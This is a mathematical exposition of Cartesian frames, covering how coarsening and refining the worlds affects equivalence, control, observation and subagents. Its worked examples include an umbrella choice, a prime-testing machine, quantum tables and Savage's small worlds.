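The frames agree at eight of the fifteen partitions. The second and third lines of the table are the finest of these, since refining either one gives back all four worlds. To tell a person in C₁ from one in G, we need the weather in both rows, so that we can ask which weather without an umbrella goes with rain under an umbrella. We can't ask this if we leave out the weather in either row.

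In the second line, the frames become equivalent without any duplicates appearing. Each table has two distinct rows and two distinct columns, and swapping the columns of one table turns it into the other. Coarsening can therefore make frames coincide either by creating duplicates for the collapse to remove, as with the snacks, or by removing a difference that blocked an exact match.

The number of partitions grows from 15 for four worlds to 115,975 for ten, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. By the results above, an agreement at one grain carries over to all coarser grains and a disagreement to all finer ones, so some partitions need no separate check. Comparing the images of the coarse tables first also helps, since a mismatch rules out equivalence at that grain.

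### How coarse is too coarse?

Almost any two agents are the same at some grain, so a claim that two agents are the same is not very informative unless it comes with a grain and some reason to accept that grain. Decision theorists have a similar worry. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished between a small world, which contains the states, acts and outcomes that a person can actually think about, and a large world with more detail than she may be able to consider. His problem of small worlds is the question of what guarantees that the best act in the small world is also the best in the large one. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the philosopher James Joyce's approach, which studies how to refine decision problems, and expect frames to be useful for this, but they don't offer a solution.

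The umbrella table shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose the person dislikes carrying an umbrella, and values being dry without one at 10, being dry with one at 8, and being wet at 0. If the chance of rain is one in ten, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it at home is worth 9, so she should leave it at home. Now suppose we coarsen the table to record only whether she gets wet. Taking the umbrella always leads to "dry", while leaving it at home leads to "wet" if it rains. Taking the umbrella therefore looks at least as good in every column and better in one, because the coarse table merges worlds that she values differently.

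A coarsening avoids this problem if it merges only worlds with equal utility. Every cell then keeps its utility, so with a fixed probability for each column, every option keeps its expected utility. The snack example meets this condition by construction, because its coarse worlds are levels of enjoyment. But this is a limited answer to Savage, because checking that two merged worlds have equal utility requires already knowing how they differ, and someone confined to a small world may not know that.

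#### Two values are too few for quantum probabilities

We can also judge a grain by the morphisms it adds. Abramsky considers these in *Big Toy Models* for his quantum tables, which give the probability of a "yes" answer for each state and question. Each question corresponds to a subspace of the space of state vectors. The answer is certain to be "yes" if the state vector lies in the subspace, and "no" if it is perpendicular to the subspace.

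These tables have very few morphisms. Abramsky proves that, for spaces with more than two dimensions, every morphism that sends different states to different states comes from a unitary or an antiunitary map. Physicists already recognise these maps as symmetries of quantum systems. Unitary maps preserve lengths and angles and describe, among other things, how an isolated system changes over time. Antiunitary maps also involve complex conjugation and describe symmetries such as time reversal. Abramsky derives these maps from the equation for a morphism rather than putting them into the definition.

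Probabilities take infinitely many values, so Abramsky asks whether a finite set of values would do. There are two standard ways to reduce them to two values. One records only whether "yes" is possible, merging all the probabilities above 0. The other records only whether "yes" is certain, merging all those below 1. He shows that both admit morphisms that don't correspond to any physical symmetry.

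For example, in a three-dimensional space, let g double the first coordinate of each vector, and let h send each subspace S to the subspace that g stretches onto S. A vector lies in h(S) exactly when its stretched version lies in S, so (g, h) is a morphism if the table only records whether "yes" is certain. But it changes the probabilities. Let S be the first axis, which g maps to itself, so h(S) = S. The probability of "yes" to S is 1/2 in the state (1, 1, 0) and 4/5 in the stretched state (2, 1, 0). Neither "yes" is certain, so the two-valued table has the same entry for both. A similar construction using the subspace perpendicular to S works for the table that records whether "yes" is possible.

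Three values are enough. Abramsky keeps 0 and 1 and merges everything in between into "maybe". The stretch then no longer gives a morphism. Let S be the line through (2, −1, 0). Since the new table still records certainty, h must send S to the line through (1, −1, 0), as before. The state (1, 1, 0) is perpendicular to that line, so its probability of "yes" is 0. But the stretched state (2, 1, 0) is not perpendicular to S, and its probability of "yes" is 9/25, which the table records as "maybe". A morphism requires these two entries to be equal. Abramsky's general proof works because his theorem about symmetries depends only on whether each probability is 0, 1 or something else. He leaves open whether some less obvious reduction to two values might also work.

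This is consistent with the earlier result that every coarsening that merges worlds adds morphisms somewhere. Abramsky's three-valued reduction adds some among other frames, but none among quantum tables if we again count only morphisms that keep different states different. So whether a grain is fine enough depends on which frames we want to compare. The number of worlds that disappear is a poor guide, since going from infinitely many probabilities to three values is harmless here, but going from three to two by either standard route is not.

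The two-valued tables give each quantum system extra symmetries with itself, but a check for equivalence alone would have missed this damage. Tables for spaces of the same finite dimension are equivalent from the start, and those for different finite dimensions remain inequivalent in both two-valued versions. For instance, in the table that records certainty, the dimension is the size of the smallest set of states that all answer "yes" only to the question that every state answers "yes".

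#### Partitions into rectangles

Garrabrant suggests a condition on the table itself. In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post of the series, he singles out frames that are a "partition into rectangles". In these frames, for any two options and any two environments,

if a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₁, then a₀·e₀ = a₀·e₁.

He reads this as requiring the worlds to be detailed enough to fit the division into agent and environment, and thinks one could prove much more about such frames than about frames in general. He leaves this for future work.

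The name comes from the pattern each world makes in the table. Suppose w appears in row a₀ and column e₀, and also in row a₁ and column e₁. By the condition, w also appears in row a₀ and column e₁ and, if we exchange the two cells and apply the condition again, in row a₁ and column e₀. So the cells containing w are all the combinations of certain rows with certain columns, and they form a rectangle if we move those rows and columns next to each other. Copying rows or columns, or deleting duplicates, only changes the size of the rectangles, so if a frame satisfies the condition, every equivalent frame does too.

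C₁ satisfies it because each of its four worlds fills a single cell. Now coarsen the table to "wet" and "dry", where she gets wet only if it rains and she has no umbrella:

| C₁, wet or dry | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | dry | dry |
| **n** | wet | dry |

"Dry" appears in row n under sun and in row u under rain, so the condition would require "dry" in row n under rain, but the table has "wet" there. The three dry cells form an L instead of a rectangle.

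In a rectangle, knowing the world tells us which options and which environments are possible, but learning the option then tells us nothing more about the environment. In the L, the two are linked because the world "dry" can result from her choice or from the weather, and we can't tell which from the world alone. If we learn that she stayed dry, and then that she had no umbrella, we can infer that the sun was shining.

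If each world determines which environment it came from, the condition holds, because the cells containing a given world all lie in one column and so form a rectangle one column wide. This is why C₂, where she looks out of the window first, also passes. The world ur appears in two of its rows, but only under rain. The snack table fails even before coarsening. "Orange" appears when the person asks for chocolate and there are only oranges, and when she doesn't ask and there are both oranges and chocolate, but not when she asks and there are both, so its cells don't form a rectangle. The condition can therefore rule out a table that seems usable for deciding what to ask for.

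The condition is also an odd measure of detail. If we merge "wet" and "dry" into one world, the table becomes a single rectangle and passes again, although it now contains no information. So C₁ can pass, fail and pass again as we coarsen it. Eight of its fifteen grains pass, and some of these lose differences that matter. Suppose we always record whether she has the umbrella, but record the weather only when she doesn't. C₁ and G then both satisfy the condition and are equivalent at that grain, even though the weather depends on her choice in only one of them.

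## What coarsening does to control, observation and subagents

We can also use coarsening to compare a detailed description of an agent with a rougher one. The agent has the same control over any property that both descriptions can express. However, it may be able to observe a fact in the coarse description that it can't observe in the detailed one. Subagents, such as the members of a team, remain subagents after coarsening, and an agent can also become a subagent of another when it wasn't one before.

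### Control

Let p be a surjective function from W to V, and let S be a subset of W. S is expressible in V if p never merges a world in S with a world outside S. In that case, some set T of coarse worlds contains p(w) exactly when w is in S. For example, if p discards the weather, it merges ur with us and nr with ns. "She has an umbrella" is expressible, because it is true in both ur and us and false in both nr and ns. "It rains" isn't expressible, because it is true in ur and false in us.

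For any frame C over W, S is ensurable in C exactly when T is ensurable in p°(C). An option a ensures S if a·e is in S for every environment e. Since a·e is in S exactly when p(a·e) is in T, an option ensures S in C exactly when it ensures T in p°(C). Replacing "in" with "outside" proves the same for preventable sets, and therefore for controllable ones.

This result, which *Functors and Coarse Worlds* calls trivial, means that coarsening never gives an agent control over anything new. It only makes some of the things the agent controls impossible to express. In C₁, for example, the person controls only whether she has an umbrella. She therefore controls something at only four of the fifteen grains, those that always record the umbrella and record the weather always, never, only when she has an umbrella, or only when she doesn't. In C₂, where she looks out of the window first, she also controls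 whether the umbrella matches the weather, which adds three grains for a total of seven.

A weaker result holds for sets that can't be described in terms of V. Let p(S) be the set of coarse worlds p(w) with w in S. If S is ensurable in C, then p(S) is ensurable in p°(C), because the row that lay inside S now lies inside p(S). The same doesn't hold for controllability. The set S = {ur, us} is controllable in C₁, but if p drops the umbrella, p(S) is {r, s}, which is all of V, and she can't prevent that.

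The two simplest coarsenings of C₁ turn the same person into opposite kinds of agent. If we forget the umbrella, her two rows become duplicates, and the table collapses to a single row:

| C₁, weather only | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u or n** | r | s |

If we forget the weather, the two columns become duplicates instead:

| C₁, umbrella only | r or s |
|---|---|
| **u** | u |
| **n** | n |

She controls nothing in the first table and everything in the second. The tables don't contradict each other, because she controlled the umbrella but not the weather all along. Whether an agent is "powerless" or "in full control" depends on what V records, so we learn little about an agent from either phrase alone.

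An agent can also lose all its control while its choice still affects the outcome. If the worlds record only whether she gets wet, her two options are the rows (dry, dry) and (wet, dry). She can guarantee that she stays dry but not that she gets wet, so she controls nothing. She didn't control whether she got wet in the detailed table either, since she could ensure "dry" by taking the umbrella but couldn't prevent it.

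### Observation

If an agent observes a fact in the detailed description, it also observes that fact in any coarse description that can express it. Suppose S is observable in C and corresponds to T in V. For any two options a₀ and a₁, C has an option a that copies a₀ when the result is in S and a₁ when it isn't. The same a works in p°(C):

- if p(a·e) is in T, then a·e is in S, so a·e = a₀·e and therefore p(a·e) = p(a₀·e);
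- if p(a·e) is outside T, then a·e is outside S, so a·e = a₁·e and therefore p(a·e) = p(a₁·e).

This argument doesn't work in reverse. To control S, an agent only needs rows that lie on the right side of S, and coarsening keeps every world on the same side. To observe S, the agent needs an option a whose worlds equal those of a₀ or a₁. But p can map different worlds to the same element of V, so in the coarse table a only has to match a₀ or a₁ in the respects that V records.

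C₁ already shows this. The person can't observe rain at the finest grain, but three other grains can express rain, and she observes it at all of them. If the worlds only record the weather, she is a bystander and observes everything. If they always record the weather but record the umbrella only when the sun shines, her table has two different rows:

| C₁, umbrella only recorded in sun | r | s |
|---|---|---|
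| **u** | r | us |
| **n** | r | ns |

"No umbrella if it rains, otherwise an umbrella" is now the row (r, us), which is the same as taking the umbrella. The opposite policy is the same as leaving it at home. She has every policy that depends on rain, because her choice makes no recorded difference when it rains. The third grain works the same way with rain and sun exchanged, and in all three cases she gains an observation only by losing a choice.

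Some facts stay unobservable however much we coarsen, as long as we can still express them. By the earlier lemma, each column lies wholly inside or wholly outside an observable set. A column of C is wholly inside S exactly when the same column of p°(C) is wholly inside T, and likewise for outside. So if the agent's choice affects whether a fact holds in some environment, the agent can't observe that fact in C or in any coarsening that still expresses it. Coarsening can supply the conditional options that observation requires, but it can't remove this dependence on the agent's choice.

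### The machine that tests for primes

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives an example in which an agent gains an observation and still has a real choice in every environment. An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. There are two environments, one in which the number is prime and one in which it isn't. Finding out takes a lot of energy, which makes the machine hot. The AI can also answer without thinking, with or without wasting the energy first.

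The worlds record three things, with one letter for each: whether the number is prime (P) or not (N), whether the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and whether the machine is hot (H) or cold (C). In PAC, for example, the number is prime, the machine correctly calls it prime, and the machine is cold. We can call the frame M:

| M | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
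| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **don't think, say "prime"** | PAC | NIC |
| **don't think, say "not prime"** | PIC | NAC |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | PAH | NIH |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | PIH | NAH |

To observe primality, the machine would need, among other conditional policies, one that matches "don't think, say 'prime'" if the number is prime and "don't think, say 'not prime'" if it isn't. That policy must give PAC in the first case and NAC in the second, which means answering correctly in both cases while staying cold. M has no such row, because the machine has to compute to be right in both cases, and computing makes it hot. So primality isn't observable in M.

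Now let p delete the third letter. Wasting energy becomes a duplicate of not thinking, so six rows collapse to four:

| M without heat | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PA | NA |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PI | NI |
| **say "prime"** | PA | NI |
| **say "not prime"** | PI | NA |

Each column contains two different worlds, and the four rows give every combination of a world from the first column with one from the second. C₂ has the same pattern. The policy that was missing is now the first row, and every other conditional policy is present too, so primality is observable.

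Adding the missing row to M would not have made primality observable. Each column of M has four different worlds, so observing primality requires a row for each of the sixteen combinations, and M has only six. One of the ten missing rows is "answer incorrectly in both cases and stay cold". In another eight, the machine runs hot in one environment and stays cold in the other, as in "run hot if the number is prime, otherwise stay cold". These rows are needed because a machine that could find out whether the number is prime without heating up could use the answer to decide whether to switch on a heater.

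#### What the coarse description leaves out

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the fact. An agent follows a conditional policy if it is indistinguishable from one fixed policy when S holds and from another when it doesn't. A machine that computes that a number is prime differs internally from one that just says so, but this prevents observation only if the worlds record the difference. In this example the difference is the heat produced by the computation, which the coarse table leaves out.

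The size of a side effect doesn't matter, because observation requires the two worlds to be equal. If W records it, a temperature rise of a thousandth of a degree prevents observation just as a fire would. Looking out of a window also has a side effect, such as a second spent at the window. If W records that second and the person can also choose without looking, she doesn't observe rain. Recording her whole policy in W prevented observation earlier, but recording a trace of the looking is often enough.

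Running hot only matters if the machine can avoid it. Suppose we remove the two cold rows from M, so that the machine always runs hot. The four remaining rows contain every combination of PAH or PIH with NAH or NIH, so primality is observable without deleting anything from the worlds. The machine now observes more because it has fewer options. This is formally correct, but it is a good reason not to read "M can't observe primality" as "M can't find out whether the number is prime".

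The machine's control over whether its answer is accurate is a better sign that it can find out whether the number is prime. One row contains only accurate answers and another only inaccurate ones. Because coarsening preserves control, the machine has this control both with and without heat. The person in C₁, by contrast, can't see the weather and can't ensure that her umbrella matches it. Control over a match isn't always evidence of information, because an agent that decides both the weather and the umbrella can also make them match. But in M the environment settles whether the number is prime, at both grains. An agent that can guarantee a match with a fact it doesn't influence must be able to respond to that fact somehow. This test for access to a fact has the advantage that adding detail to the worlds can't reverse its result.

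### Subagents

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sales department as a subagent of a corporation. A personal assistant in that department may be a subagent of both the department and the corporation, but not of the finance department. They also describe someone who commits to a choice as a subagent of her earlier self, because she has fewer options afterwards.

Of the several equivalent definitions of a subagent, the easiest to use in proofs is the one that *cartesian frames definitions* calls the covering definition. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W. C's agent is a subagent of D's agent, written C ◃ D, if for every environment e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment f of D such that h(f) = e.

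Suppose C's agent is a football player and D's agent is her team, so that the player's environment includes her teammates. Once we fix what her teammates do, the function g maps each of her options to the resulting option for the whole team. The environment f contains only what lies outside the team, such as the opponents. The definition requires that every environment of the player can be split into such a g and f.

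The morphism can differ between environments, because the teammates can do different things. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the definition is equivalent to having one morphism whose backward function h reaches every environment of C, but that condition is too strong. They want every frame over W to be a subagent of ⊥, the frame with one column in which the agent can pick any world. Since ⊥ has only one environment, a single h can reach only one environment of C. The definition itself does make every frame a subagent of ⊥, because it allows a separate morphism for each environment of C.

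Coarsening preserves subagents. If C ◃ D, then for each environment e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment f of D such that h(f) = e. The pair (g, h) is also a morphism from p°(C) to p°(D), and h(f) = e still holds because coarsening changes neither the environments nor h. Therefore p°(C) ◃ p°(D).

#### Commitment and teams

A player on a team and a person who makes a commitment are subagents in different ways. A commitment removes some of the agent's options, which amounts to deleting rows, and leaves the environment the same. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result an additive subagent. For example, a driver who rules out the country road is an additive subagent of the driver who could still take it. The player is a multiplicative subagent of the team. The outcome depends on x, what the player does; y, what the rest of the team does; and z, what happens outside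 the team. The team chooses x and y, and its environment is z. The player chooses only x, so the player's environment includes y as well as z.

Additive and multiplicative subagents remain so after coarsening. For additive subagents, the smaller table is still the larger one with some rows missing after we apply p to every cell. For multiplicative subagents, we replace the outcome of x, y and z with its coarse version, and the division into three parts doesn't change. Both definitions require a match only up to biextensional equivalence, which coarsening preserves.

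Additive and multiplicative subagents are enough to build all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C₀ ◃ C₁ exactly when there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. So we can always get from an agent to its subagent by first having the agent give up some options and then moving part of what remains into the environment. If we coarsen all three frames, we also get a decomposition of the coarse relation.

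An agent can ensure everything that a subagent can, provided the subagent has at least one environment. This is because the definition then gives a morphism from the subagent's frame to the agent's, and morphisms preserve ensurable sets. But the agent may control things that none of its subagents controls. Garrabrant originally claimed otherwise for sums of frames, and deleted the claim when a reader produced a counterexample.

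When we record only "wet" and "dry", the reader's first frame has the same pattern as C₁. Its agent can guarantee staying dry but not getting wet. In the second frame, the agent can guarantee getting wet, perhaps by standing under a sprinkler, but not staying dry. Neither agent controls whether somebody gets wet. The agent of the sum does, because it chooses between the two frames and so can guarantee either result. The coarse description of a whole can therefore show control even when the coarse descriptions of its parts show none.

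#### Coarsening can create subagents

The converse of the preservation result is false. At the coarsest grain, all non-empty frames are equivalent and therefore subagents of each other. The subagent relation can also appear at a grain that still records something of interest.

C₁ is a subagent of C₂ (C₁ ◃ C₂), because C₂ becomes C₁ if the person commits to ignoring the weather. C₂ isn't a subagent of C₁. A morphism from C₂ to C₁ would have to match rain with rain and sun with sun, since otherwise the worlds couldn't be equal. It would then have to send "umbrella only if it rains" to a row with ur under rain and ns under sun, but C₁ has no such row.

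Now forget the weather. C₁ becomes the table with one column, in which she simply decides about the umbrella. C₂ keeps two columns and four rows:

| C₂, umbrella only | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | u | u |
| **n** | n | n |
| **u↔r** | u | n |
| **u↔s** | n | u |

There are now two morphisms from this table to the one-column table. The first sends each option to the world it gives in rain and translates the single column back into r. The second does the same for s. Together they cover both columns, so C₂ has become a subagent of C₁. C₁ is still a subagent of C₂, by the preservation result. But the coarse tables are not equivalent, because neither has duplicates left and they have different sizes.

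So two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. Garrabrant has an example with the same structure. Alice and Bob are getting dessert, and Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. Her table has two columns, one for each decision Bob might make, and three rows:

| Alice | Bob decides on cake | Bob decides on pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
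| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

As a team, Alice and Bob have a one-column table in which they get either cake or pie, and Alice is a subagent of the team because she is a member of it. But Alice can also commit to deciding by herself. That removes the third row of her table, which makes its two columns duplicates, so the table collapses to the team's. The team's frame is therefore also a subagent of Alice's, through her commitment. In the umbrella example, the weather corresponds to Bob. With the option u↔r, the agent carries the umbrella exactly when it rains, and with u↔s, exactly when it is sunny.

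If two nonempty frames are subagents of each other, they have morphisms in both directions, so their agents ensure and control the same sets. But frames with morphisms in both directions aren't always subagents of each other, as the earlier lottery example shows. The frame with the lottery has a column in which buying a ticket wins the prize, and a frame that never leads to a prize can't cover that column.

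Garrabrant doesn't have a full description of which frames are subagents of each other. For finite frames, he informally conjectures that adding and deleting options that resemble mixed strategies in game theory is always enough to turn one such frame into the other. A mixed strategy chooses among other strategies at random, and "let Bob decide" is similar if Bob stands in for a coin that the rest of the environment can't see. The conjecture fails for infinite frames. He gives an infinite table from which one can delete the top row repeatedly, and each resulting table and the one before it are subagents of each other.

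### Observing something later

The examples so far treat a choice as a single event, even when it is a policy for a whole year. Garrabrant uses subagents to describe an agent that learns something partway through carrying out its choice. This involves an operation called externalizing, which moves part of what the agent decides into its environment.

*cartesian frames definitions* defines externalizing for any partition T of W. Two options belong to the same group if, in every environment, they lead to worlds in the same part of T. In the new frame, the environment picks a group and one of the original environments, and the agent picks only which member of that group to use. The agent's choice must cover every group the environment could pick, so each new option is a function that selects one member from each group. The result is always a multiplicative subagent of the original agent.

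In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number one digit at a time. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe can choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit or choose its opposite, so Yosef's table has four columns. Yosef has eight options, because he chooses 0 or 1 for the first digit and has four ways of choosing the third: 0, 1, the same as the second digit, or its opposite.

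Yosef knows the second digit when he chooses the third, but he can't observe it in this table. If Zoe copies the first digit, the second digit depends on Yosef's own choice, so that column contains both values. We therefore externalize the first digit. Yosef's eight options fall into two groups of four, one for each first digit. Each of his new options consists of one option from each group, so there are 4 × 4 = 16. Merging duplicate columns leaves four, one for each combination of the first two digits. The sixteen options are all the ways to choose the third digit as a function of the first two, so the second digit is now observable.

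In general, Garrabrant calls a partition observable in C after time T if it is observable in the frame that results from externalizing T. T can be called a time because, if worlds are complete histories, each moment defines a partition that groups the histories that agree up to that moment. Later moments give finer partitions. He proves that as T gets finer, the agent never gains control and never loses observations. Yosef, for instance, gives up control of the first digit and can then observe the first two. At the end of time, when T separates all worlds, the agent has only one option left, so it controls nothing and observes everything.

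Garrabrant also suggests studying pairs of partitions where some subagent can choose the first while observing the second. Yosef can choose the first and third digits while observing nothing, or the third digit while observing the first two. If a pair meets this condition, coarser versions of both partitions do too, except in the trivial case where nothing is left to choose. Making one partition more detailed may require making the other less so, and Garrabrant thinks the limit of this trade-off looks a lot like time.

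#### Are coarse observation and later observation the same thing?

Coarsening involves a similar exchange, since it can hide controllable sets and make new sets observable. In a comment on future work, Garrabrant suggests that the two kinds of partial observation may be similar enough to share a definition.

A reader replied with a sketch of a negative result that uses the prime-testing machine. Let p replace every cold world with the corresponding hot one, so that PAC becomes PAH, and so on, instead of deleting the temperature. Applying p to M gives a "heated" frame with the same information as the frame without heat, but it is still over the original eight worlds, so we can compare it with M directly. Primality is observable in the heated frame. The reader claims that no partition T turns M into a frame equivalent to the heated one by externalizing.

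The reader calls this only suggestive and only sketches a proof, but the missing steps are easy to add. Externalizing never removes a world from the image. If option a gives the world w in environment e, then in the new frame the environment can pick a's group together with e, and the agent has an option that selects a from that group, which again gives w. Externalizing doesn't add worlds either, since every cell of the new table comes from a cell of the old one. The image of M therefore still contains all eight worlds after externalizing, while the image of the heated frame contains only the four hot ones. Equivalent frames have the same image, so these two can't be equivalent.

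This proves the claim, but it shows only that externalizing can't reproduce this particular coarsening. The proof doesn't use primality or observation, and it would apply to any function that removes worlds from the image. It doesn't rule out a more general definition that includes both externalizing and coarsening as special cases, which is what Garrabrant was asking for.

Suppose we externalize the machine's temperature, so that the new agent no longer decides whether it runs hot, only what to do in each case. M has four hot options and two cold ones, so the new agent has 4 × 2 = 8 options. When the machine is hot, the agent has every combination of answers, but when it is cold, the agent still can't be right in both environments, so it can't observe whether the number is prime. It can observe whether the number is prime *and* the machine is hot, because it has all the conditional policies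 when the machine is hot, and when the machine is cold the condition is false whether or not the number is prime.

Coarsening drops the heat produced by computing from the worlds, so the machine observes primality unconditionally. Externalizing keeps the heat but treats it as already settled, so the machine observes primality only if it has spent the energy. Deleting the temperature after externalizing it doesn't remove this difference. The environment can still hold the machine in the cold group, where it has no option that answers correctly in both cases, so primality remains unobservable even though the worlds no longer include heat.

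## Returning to a finer description

Refining a table requires choices, whereas coarsening it doesn't, because each detailed world belongs to exactly one coarse world. If V records only the umbrella, the coarse world u stands for both ur and us, so V doesn't determine which of them to write in a cell that contains u.

A right inverse of p is a function q from V to W that picks one detailed version of each coarse world, so that p(q(v)) = v for every v in V. If p forgets the weather, it has four right inverses:

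| | u becomes | n becomes |
|---|---|---|
| **rain either way** | ur | nr |
| **rain follows the umbrella** | ur | ns |
| **rain avoids the umbrella** | us | nr |
| **sun either way** | us | ns |

We could choose one of these and apply it to every cell, and coarsening the result would give back the table we started from. But any choice adds a claim about the weather that the coarse table doesn't support. The first makes rain inevitable. With the second, the person's two options lead to ur and ns, so she controls whether it rains.

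### Letting the environment fill in the details

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* avoids this choice by handing it to the environment. Let C = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W whose options are the coarse worlds, so that each column e turns every coarse world v into a detailed world v·e. For any frame D = (B, F, ⋆) over V, define a frame over W by

C°(D) = (B, F × E, ⋄), where b⋄(f, e) = (b⋆f)·e.

The options stay the same, but each environment is now a pair. The first member, f, determines which coarse world option b leads to, and the second, e, determines the finer world that results. Like p°, C° acts on morphisms and keeps equivalent frames equivalent.

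To refine without favouring any right inverse, we use the frame R that has all of them as its columns, with v·q = q(v). If D is the umbrella-only table, which has one column, then R°(D) has four:

| | rain either way | rain follows the umbrella | rain avoids the umbrella | sun either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | ur | us | us |
| **n** | nr | ns | nr | ns |

The first and last columns of R° are those of C₁, where the weather does not depend on the umbrella, and the middle two are those of G, where it does. Both frames coarsen to the same umbrella-only table, so no method could recover each of them from that table alone.

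The refining frame R is for someone who knows nothing about how the forgotten details depend on the rest. Someone who knows more can use a refining frame with fewer columns. With only the columns "rain either way" and "sun either way", C° gives back C₁, and with only the other two columns, it gives G.

The same construction gives another definition of a subagent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a frame X is a subagent of a frame Y exactly when X ≃ Y°(Z) for some frame Z whose worlds are Y's options. If X's agent is a football player and Y's agent is her team, then in Z she and her teammates together produce the team's option, and in Y that option and the opponents produce the result. Refinement has the same two steps, with a coarse world in place of the team's option.

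### Refining first, then coarsening

**Theorem.** If p is surjective, then p°(R°(D)) ≃ D for every frame D over V.

To prove this, take the cell of R°(D) for option b and environment (f, q), which contains q(b⋆f). Applying p gives p(q(b⋆f)) = b⋆f, because q is a right inverse. So column (f, q) of p°(R°(D)) is a copy of D's column f, whatever q is. Since p is surjective, every coarse world has at least one detailed version, so at least one right inverse exists and every column of D appears at least once. Deleting the extra copies leaves a frame equivalent to D. (If V is infinite, the existence of a right inverse may depend on the axiom of choice.)

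For example, if we forget the weather in the four-column table, all four columns become (u, n) and merge into one. The proof requires only that the refining frame has at least one column and that every column is a right inverse, so the theorem also holds for the smaller refining frames that lead to C₁ and G.

The theorem fails in the other order. Forgetting the weather makes the two columns of C₁ identical, and refining the result produces eight columns, of which four are distinct. Removing the repeated columns leaves a four-column table. Neither this table nor C₁ has duplicates, and they have different sizes, so R°(p°(C₁)) is not equivalent to C₁.

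The original columns are still among the four here, but refining doesn't always recover the original columns. In the table M of the machine that tests for primes, the "prime" column contains both PAH and PAC, a correct answer from a hot machine and one from a cold machine. If we forget the heat and then refine, no column contains both, because each right inverse picks only one version of PA.

Refinement also treats agent and environment differently. C° preserves products but not sums or duals, so we can't always refine a composite agent part by part, although we can coarsen it that way. Suppose one agent can only carry an umbrella in the left hand and another only in the right, and V records neither the hand nor the weather. If we sum their frames and then refine the result, both hands get the same weather in every column, so the two options are duplicates. If we refine each frame first,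 the sum has a column that pairs the left hand with rain and the right hand with sun.

### What the agent keeps and loses

For any set S of detailed worlds, let S⁻ be the set of coarse worlds whose detailed versions all lie in S. The agent of R°(D) can ensure S exactly when the agent of D can ensure S⁻. An option b ensures S in R°(D) if q(b⋆f) is in S for every f and every q. As q varies, q(b⋆f) takes every detailed version of b⋆f as a value, so this condition holds exactly when b⋆f is in S⁻ for every f, which means that b ensures S⁻ in D.

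If S is expressible in V, S⁻ is its coarse counterpart. Control over such a set is therefore the same in the original table, the coarse table and the refined one. In the umbrella example, the person still controls whether she has an umbrella. She can ensure the same seven sets as in C₁, because her rows still consist of {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. But the environment, which controlled only the weather in C₁, now also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather.

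The person in C₂, who looks out of the window first, does lose the ability to ensure that her umbrella matches the weather. Once we forget the weather, her rows u↔r and u↔s each contain both u and n, so after refinement each contains all four worlds. The option u↔r, "umbrella only if it rains", can now even lead to the world us, because column r now stands for any environment in which this option produces an umbrella, rather than for rain.

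Coarsening a frame and then refining it with R can remove ensurable sets but never add any, because each new row contains every world in the original row.

If we forget the umbrella instead, C₁ becomes a single row containing r and s. Refining it gives a single row containing ur, nr, us and ns, so the environment decides whether she has an umbrella and she has no choice to make. We could let her fill in the missing detail by swapping agent and environment before refining and swapping them back afterwards. But this gives C₂, where she chooses separately for each kind of weather, and not C₁, where she chooses without knowing the weather.

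The round trip can also create observations. If an option matches a₀ when a fact holds and a₁ when it doesn't, it still does after any right inverse fills in the details. So a fact that is observable in the coarse description remains observable after refinement. The prime-testing machine can't observe primality in M, but it can once we forget the heat, and it still can when we put the heat back with R. Within each column of the refined table, a correct answer has the same temperature whether the machine computed it or guessed. The machine no longer controls its temperature, so the side effect that prevented the observation is gone.

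### Savage's small worlds

Refinement matters for decisions because people usually choose between outcomes that they describe coarsely. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) starts from an idealised person who makes only one decision in his life, which is how to live. The states of the "grand world" settle everything relevant to that decision. Actual decisions are smaller. In Savage's example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The enjoyment he would get from each option seems definite but depends on later events. The convertible, which is more fragile, is only worth having if he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for, and he will need the money if someone in his family falls ill.

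Savage therefore builds a small world out of the grand one. He partitions the grand-world states, and each part becomes a small-world state. He then takes some grand-world acts, which are functions from grand-world states to final outcomes, and treats them as the small world's consequences. "Owning the convertible" is one such consequence, since its value depends on the holiday, the family's health and many other things.

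An act in the small world assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state. To find the act's final outcome in a grand-world state s, we take the consequence k that it assigns to the small-world state containing s, and evaluate k at s. This has the same form as C°, with k as the coarse world and s filling in the details, but Savage pairs a small-world state only with the grand-world states inside it, while C° allows every pair.

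Savage formally defines preferences between small-world acts to match those between the corresponding grand-world acts. Since these preferences can't differ, he asks instead whether the small world leads to the right probabilities. He calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies his seven postulates for rational preference, and a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world.

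The utilities always agree, which Savage found somewhat surprising. The probabilities may not. Let P be the grand-world probability, let B be an event in the small world, and let g and h be consequences such that h has the higher expected utility. The probability that fits the person's small-world preferences is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) ÷ E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the expected advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is the same advantage given B. So Q exaggerates the probability of events in which the better prize is worth more than usual. A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm exactly when

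E(h − g | B) = E(h − g)

for all consequences g and h and every event B of positive probability. In other words, learning which small-world state holds must not change how much better one consequence is expected to be than another.

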